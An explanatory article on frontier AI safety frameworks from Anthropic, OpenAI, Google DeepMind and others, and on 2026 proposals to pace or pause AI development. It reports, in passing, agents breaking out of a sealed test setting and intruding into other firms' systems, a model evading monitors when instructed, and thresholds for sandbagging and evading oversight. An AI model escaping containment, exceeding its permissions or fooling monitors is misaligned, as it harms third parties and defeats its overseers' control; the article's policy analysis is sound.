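# Frontier AI safety frameworks and the proposals to slow AI development

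## What are safety frameworks, and what counts as slowing down?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI models states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and nine other companies had published their own by the end of 2025. In 2026, leaders of several of these companies argued that the development of such models might have to slow down, and asked governments to help prepare for it. A slowdown limits the speed of development regardless of what a particular test has found, whereas a framework makes a company's next step depend on its test results.

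Sixteen companies agreed to a definition of frontier AI at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text. They define it as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A chess program never qualifies, however strong, because it isn't general-purpose. The term is also relative, so a model stops qualifying as better ones appear. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that alarmed many people in early 2023, is no longer a frontier model.

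The frameworks cover a narrow range of harms. In the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) covered only catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left bias, misinformation and privacy to other work.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). According to the December 2025 edition, the dangers the frameworks cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some companies also include loss of control.

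The worry about biological weapons is that a model could give a would-be attacker the expert advice they lack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

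*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes loss of control as an event in which an AI system evades its makers and gathers resources on its own in order to copy itself and gain power. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed a milder case. Some of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken out of a sealed test setting, got onto the internet and forced their way into the systems of at least two other firms. The automation of AI research is a different sort of danger because it affects how soon all the others arrive.

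### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development if necessary until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out this general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

In Karnofsky's example, X is the level of skill at which a model could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one, with a substantial chance of success. Most companies call such a level a capability threshold. Y has two parts. First, users must be unable to get such advice from the model even if they try hard, so the company has to defeat "jailbreaks", the patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules. Second, the company must guard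 the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A company that cannot do both should not release such a model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that, in practice, the company would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, before any model reached the threshold.

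Testers cannot directly measure whether a model has reached X, because that would mean giving untrained people the model and basic equipment and seeing whether they could produce and release a weapon. Most testers therefore set easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is very unlikely to manage the real task, provided the testers have made a serious effort to get its best performance. A pass is much less informative, because the model may be dangerous or may have memorised similar questions. Some companies allow for this uncertainty by acting when a model comes near the threshold. For the same reason, the companies that added safeguards in 2025 had not established that their models could help a novice build a weapon, but could no longer rule it out.

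Conditional promises are attractive partly because people can accept them without agreeing on when the danger will arrive, or whether it will. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects the safeguards next year too, while a sceptic expects to pay for little more than some tests. But the promise only works if those tests detect dangerous abilities, since an ability they miss won't trigger the safeguards.

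### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic credited the underlying idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and to METR, which was then called ARC Evals and had been advising several parties on such policies. A week after the policy took effect, METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which describes what a good policy should contain. In it, a developer sets out which abilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections it needs until then, how it will test for early warnings, what it will do if a model crosses a limit before the protections are ready, and how others can check that it keeps its word. Anthropic said it would pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

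METR expected voluntary commitments like these to be insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation. In October 2023 it reworded the passage on this point because readers worried that it would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable global pause, if one were possible.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks, and in May 2024 the idea became an industry norm, at least on paper. At the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, would each publish a framework by the next summit, in France. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds, with input from governments and others it trusted.

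Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine with conditions for halting release and eight with conditions for halting development. Ten came from original Seoul signatories and two from Magic and NVIDIA. The other six original signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) are not on METR's list. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen companies in China, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024, pledging to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since used the frameworks as a foundation for regulation.

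### What people mean by slowing down

The mildest step described as slowing down is withholding one model from release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026. The company can still use the model internally and train the next one. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing it, such as theft of the weights or the model escaping during internal work. Withholding a model protects against misuse by the public but does not reduce the risks of possessing it.

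A pause goes further and stops the training or release of more capable models for some time. The best-known demand for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Other AI work could continue, and the laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety protocols under independent audit. Anthropic's policy, published six months later, also promised to pause, but only if the company's own tests gave it a reason to.

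In October 2025 the same institute, the Future of Life Institute, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would have no fixed end date and would be lifted only once there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. More than 71,000 people have signed. The institute lists an unlikely mix of signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice. The statement applies to a future kind of system, whereas the 2023 proposal applied to whatever came straight after GPT-4.

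Pacing is gentler than either. Companies keep making their models more capable, but deliberately do so more slowly so that safety work can keep up. This is harder to verify than a pause, because an observer needs a measure of how fast a company's models are improving and some view of how fast is too fast, rather than just knowing whether the company is still training more capable models.

Much of what company leaders and staff asked for in 2026 was the means to slow down later, which is different from all of these. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help create tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The statement's title, "Pacing the Frontier", is easy to misread. The signatories asked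 only for the ability to slow down, not for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Anthropic's position had caused the same confusion in June. The company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, a line that Scientific American quoted in full. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. These positions are very different, because a company can consistently ask for the option to pause while continuing development at full speed.

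Any of these measures also has different implications depending on who takes it. A company may act alone. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its 2023 policy as one it was "unilaterally adopting". The danger of acting alone is that cautious developers fall behind while careless ones continue. METR raised this concern in 2023. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic relied on it in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

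Companies may instead agree among themselves that each one's restraint will depend on the others'. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the laboratories to do this, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. The Seoul commitments resemble such an agreement because sixteen companies signed the same text, but they fall short of one because nothing in the text makes one company's conduct depend on another's.

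Agreement among states goes further, because governments can bind companies that would never have volunteered. Seoul also produced an agreement among states, which is easy to confuse with the companies' one. In a ministerial statement, 27 nations undertook to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but they did not set any thresholds there.

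### Recursive self-improvement

Most of the 2026 proposals are based on the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. People have long chosen the experiments, judged the results and planned the next model, with AI as an increasingly able assistant. Once models can do those jobs too, each better model shortens the work on the next, and progress may accelerate even if the number of human researchers doesn't grow.

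In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company was moving towards AI that could build its own successors, though AI could not yet do so unaided. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Writing code is only one part of research, so progress may not have grown as fast as code output. Still, a month earlier Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

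A company whose safety framework promises safeguards at a threshold assumes that it will have some months between the first warning signs and the dangerous model, but faster research shortens that time. Control also becomes harder if each model trains the next, because a fault in one may pass to its successors with no person in a position to notice. This is why Favaro and Clark wrote that methods for securing, monitoring and shaping such systems would matter much more. METR had already written in 2023 that sufficient protection would be extraordinarily hard to achieve for AI that could automate AI research and so cause a rapid acceleration, and that a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause.

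## What do the frameworks commit companies to do?

A framework turns the if-then promise into a procedure. The company names the dangers it will watch for, sets a capability threshold for each, tests its models, and adds safeguards to any model that reaches a threshold. Someone then decides whether to go ahead, and the company publishes some of the results. The company also revises the framework from time to time.

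The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, still seems to be in force in December 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a companion document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Google DeepMind revises its framework more often. Its web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists four versions since May 2024, the latest being version 3.1 of 17 April 2026.

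### Risks and thresholds

OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the ability to lead to harm, and testers must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something nobody could have done in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI studies five more without setting thresholds for them, including a model's ability to copy itself and survive, and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test).

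In the same revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a similar danger, harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks, automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, although neither is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

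OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, while a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. In biology, High means that the model meaningfully helps a novice make a known weapon. Critical means that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or could make a weapon from start to finish without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment.

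Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each describes the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth when Google DeepMind can no longer rule out that the model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control.

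The thresholds for automated AI research vary considerably in precision. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generational improvement (OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the company can sustain that speed for several months. The second test is quantitative, but OpenAI can only apply it after months of very fast progress, which is late for a threshold meant to halt development. The first could be met sooner, but OpenAI does not explain how it would recognise a superhuman researcher.

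Google DeepMind's framework has two levels. The lower one is reached when AI has already sped up progress "substantially" compared with the past, but the framework gives no figure for this. The higher one, which is fairly concrete, is reached when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

### Testing

OpenAI times its tests around deployments rather than on a fixed schedule. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, any internal agent that substantially advances the frontier, and existing models when the conditions of use change a lot, for instance if it publishes the weights. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

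OpenAI runs these tests with the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker would also try to get past the refusals. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to get dangerous work out of the same model.

Google DeepMind does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. For later versions, it first checks whether the model has become materially more capable. Because a model might cross a critical level between assessments, the company also sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before that happens. When a model reaches one, the company must work out how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. But if it decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may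 be just to move the alert threshold.

For automated AI research, Google DeepMind can also look at how much AI is speeding up its own work. This is sensible because the company doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into using its models for that purpose. It cannot assume this for biological weapons, where it has to allow for attackers who try harder than its testers did.

### Safeguards and halts

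Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI has to consider whether a malicious person could use it to cause harm, and whether the model could cause harm by itself because it is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its makers' intentions. OpenAI may address malicious use by arguing that the model refuses reliably, that monitors would catch the misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It may address misalignment by arguing, for example, that the model is incapable of acting alone or lacks the permissions it would need. OpenAI has to cover every plausible route to harm with at least one such argument. A Safeguards Report records the arguments, evidence and remaining risk.

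Google DeepMind does much the same, and at its critical levels it adds a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is more specific about theft. It borrows a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, in which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. The two companies attach these duties to their thresholds:

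| Threshold | Safeguards | What must wait for them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: biology and chemistry | Strong security; protection against misuse | External release |
| OpenAI, High: cyberattacks | The same, plus protection against a misaligned model | External release and large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, High: self-improvement | Strong security | Release |
| OpenAI, Critical: all three areas | Left unspecified in April 2025 | Further development |
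| Google DeepMind, critical: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Protection against misuse, with a safety case; security level 2+ recommended | External release |
| Google DeepMind, critical: AI research | Protection against misuse and misalignment, with a safety case; security level 3 or 4 recommended | External release and high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, tracked: stealth | Regular risk assessments; adequate security | External release and high-risk internal use |

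Google DeepMind also makes further development conditional on security, but it can meet the condition by judging its existing security adequate. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

That order has now had its first test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company determined on 7 August 2026 that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold for longer.

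OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had restarted the large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, and released the model on 3 September.

Development slowed and partly stopped for some weeks, while smaller-scale work went on. This may be compatible with the order to halt, because OpenAI itself specifies the safeguards that end the halt. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Instead, it used the post of 1 September, two days before the release, to describe what the safeguards had to achieve. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training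 practices.

### Who decides, and what the public learns

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and the Safeguards Report and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

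Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and describes its governance in one paragraph that doesn't name any body or officer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels and the higher security standard but calls the governance section thin.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact this information to protect safety or intellectual property. Google DeepMind focuses on informing governments. It "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

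Both companies review their frameworks at least once a year, and either can change a promise before its next model arrives. Anthropic has done so most often. METR's web page *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

### From test to consequence: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 shows how the whole procedure works. The company's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

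Anthropic's tests included a trial, reported in the model's system card, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with help from Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. This did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, because the trial had few participants and a written plan is a long way from a weapon. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not determined whether the model had crossed it, but that it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

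Two sets of safeguards followed. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, checked what users typed and what the model answered in real time, and blocked a narrow class of material about such weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around them. To protect the weights, it used more than a hundred security controls, some of them new. Two people had to approve any access to the weights, and limits on the flow of data out of its secure systems meant a thief would need a long time to copy such large files. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

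Anthropic had prepared the safeguards before it needed them, so nothing was delayed. The conditional promise worked as intended, but this was the easy case. It would have been much harder to keep if the tests had come back with the same result and the classifiers hadn't been ready. It also mattered that Anthropic's policy placed the burden of proof on showing safety. If the policy had required proof of danger, the same evidence would not have triggered any safeguards.

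### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The frameworks these four companies published in 2025 follow the same pattern but differ in what triggers a duty. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta started with catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. If it would, and Meta could not mitigate the risk, Meta would stop development. If the model gave significant help but was not enough by itself, Meta would not release it until the company had reduced the risk. A model does not uniquely enable an outcome that a rival's model already makes possible, so the commitment to stop would not apply to it.

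xAI used numbers. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 it required that its models answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons, and that they lie less than half the time on a benchmark for honesty. An outsider could check such figures, which is rare among the frameworks. But a model that lies 49 per cent of the time would pass, so precision alone doesn't make a threshold a good one.

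Microsoft tracked risks from weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and promised to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Amazon promised only to withhold deployment until appropriate safeguards were in place. Under this wording, Amazon may continue to train and store a model it considers too dangerous to release.

### The wording that decides how much a promise binds

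OpenAI says it won't deploy a High-level model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, but its commitments on outside scrutiny are much weaker. It will have third parties test a model if it thinks deeper testing is warranted, and then only "when available and feasible". Its advisory group "may opt" to ask independent experts for their opinion. Google DeepMind likewise "may engage" outsiders, including governments. California can now fine a developer for violating its own framework, which gives companies another reason to write "may", since a company can't break a promise that it may do something.

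Even a commitment that uses the word "will" is only as strict as the standard attached to it. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that this would be the right requirement for any dangerous ability at any level, so readers learn almost nothing from it about the High standard in particular. OpenAI gives pages of examples but says they are not a definitive checklist.

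There is a case for this vagueness, since nobody in 2025 could know which defences would work on the models of 2027, and a fixed list might have locked the company into bad ones. OpenAI could still have committed to a result without specifying the means. For instance, it could have set a limit on the probability of a successful attack, but it gave a figure only for the size of a severe harm.

The Astra release shows how much the frameworks leave to a company's own judgement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra followed safety restrictions better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI regards monitoring as a second line of defence, behind the model's alignment, and judged the safeguards sufficient overall. That judgement may be right, but the framework contains no figure that anyone else could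 use to check it.

#### Clauses about rivals

Both companies may also consider their competitors' conduct. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

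The reasoning is that a safeguard on one model protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help from another. This is sound for a single decision, but if several companies reason this way, each can justify relaxing its safeguards by pointing to the last one that did. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's slows this decline but cannot stop it, since the rival may weaken its own further. OpenAI could also accept weaker safeguards without announcing it. Its advisory group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not require public notice of that judgement.

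Google DeepMind sets fewer conditions. It may treat a release as less risky if a comparable public model has weaker protections, and it may accept lower security if that matches what others apply to similar models. It doesn't promise to announce when it does either, or to stay ahead of the weakest competitor. It argues that its recommended security levels will only be effective if the whole field adopts them. That argument supports an agreement, but until there is one, companies can also use it to justify falling short of those levels.

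#### Models used only inside the company

A model that automates AI research would do its most consequential work inside the company, whether or not it was released. The frameworks cover internal use unevenly. For biological weapons, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, though it requires strong security earlier. For cyberattacks, it also requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. At the High level of self-improvement, where internal use matters most, it requires only security.

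Google DeepMind reviews high-risk internal uses of its models for risks from automated research and stealth, but not for risks from weapons or cyberattacks. It considers background checks and access limits sufficient to deal with employees who might misuse a model.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, which exposed the weakness of rules that take effect at release. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that its monitoring had not covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools. It has since extended that monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. For Astra, it also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external release.

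### Grading the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They recorded a score, the supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

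The scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 per cent. The gap between these combined best practices and the median company was widest in governance, at 75 per cent against 20. Governance is probably the easiest part to fix, since audits and risk officers are already used in other industries and need no new science.

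Some of the lowest scores were in basic areas. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For loss of control, most described research they hoped to do rather than measures they would take. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

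The researchers say that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Aviation built its standards over decades, largely by learning from accidents. The scoring criteria also come from the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, and another group might weight them differently. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative than looking at how far they fall short of 100, because it shows that every practice behind the 54 per cent was feasible for at least one of them.

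A larger limitation is that the study measures what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues note that written commitments may not reflect practice, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Scores can therefore understate or overstate a company's safety practices. Google DeepMind says its actual security may often exceed the levels it recommends, but the extra security would earn it no marks. Anthropic had the highest score in 2025 but dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

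## Have the commitments held when they became costly?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It had never paused under that promise. OpenAI kept its framework, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 it stopped some of its work on new models more than once. But the framework clearly required only part of this, and management chose to do the rest.

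Anthropic's promise had always included an exception, which was narrow at first. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund point out that the second version, of October 2024, broadened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

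### Duties that the companies loosened in 2025

Anthropic revised smaller commitments before it dropped the major one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ends with a log of these changes and the company's reasons for them.

On 31 March 2025, less than two months before it applied ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic dropped a rule that it would define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and undertook instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is reasonable, but Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited much the same rule as evidence that the promise to pause was real. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic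 would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and mentioned a commitment to develop, by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, the conditions that would halt scaling beyond it.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic therefore no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights. The company argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees would be capable of such a theft. The argument is plausible for biological weapons, but the timing weakens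 it, because Anthropic changed the standard shortly before it had to meet it and outsiders cannot tell whether it could have met the old one.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025 by adding its clause about rivals, and Fortune (2025) reported that the change drew criticism. OpenAI's answer, The Decoder noted at the time, was the condition that overall risk must not rise. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the revision as a whole as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the revision also downgraded whole areas of risk, and warned that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete.

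### What replaced Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table lists both for each threshold. For known types of biological and chemical weapons, the two are nearly the same. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, and it expects these to meet its recommendation for the industry.

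Anthropic's recommendation for developers and its own plan differ most for AI that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale and controls on insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish what it finds. Anthropic could do all of this and still have weights that a state could steal, because the plan doesn't commit it to achieving the result it recommends.

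The change to Anthropic's policy affects future models, and Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. Under the old policy, Anthropic set strict safeguards by default and could lower them if its rivals did not match them. The default is now less strict, and Anthropic will raise it only if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic also removed the next automated-research threshold its models would have reached, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It no longer promises to make an "affirmative case" at that point explaining how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy also omits cyber operations, which the old one had listed only as an ability under assessment. Less than two months later, Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills.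 No threshold in its policy required this, its best-known act of restraint in 2026.

#### The roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is an internal method that finds ways around the company's safeguards better than the hundreds of people in its reward programme do combined. Another is a set of policy proposals that grow stricter as risks increase.

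Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. It says it will grade its own progress openly and try not to make a goal easier simply because it has failed to reach it. It hopes the prospect of public failure will push it to do the work, as the old requirements did before Claude Opus 4. That pressure is weaker now, because missing a goal would cause Anthropic some embarrassment but wouldn't delay a model, as missing an ASL-3 requirement would have.

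#### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks, including any that do fully autonomous research on a large scale. For each danger, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Williams and Freund write that no other frontier company explains such decisions in a structured way, and they particularly welcome the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before release.

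Anthropic can still go ahead when a report concludes that the risk is high. If its case depends on the argument that other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must then approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide.

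Chris Painter of METR liked Anthropic's emphasis on open reporting but worried, in comments quoted by Mowshowitz, that without fixed thresholds the danger may grow slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and they doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect.

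Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic decides whether a report meets both conditions. But the terms of a review are strong. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see almost everything, and they may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details. Anthropic was already running pilots in February, and in October METR published a critical review of part of one report. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

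#### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A describes two situations in which Anthropic commits to delaying development and release. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, has strong safety measures. Anthropic must then match or exceed those measures before it continues. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

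The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave up its old promise because it expected that kind of race.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2 April 2026) partly responds to this gap by adding that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that the appendix doesn't cover. The addition makes clear that Anthropic is free to pause but doesn't require it to.

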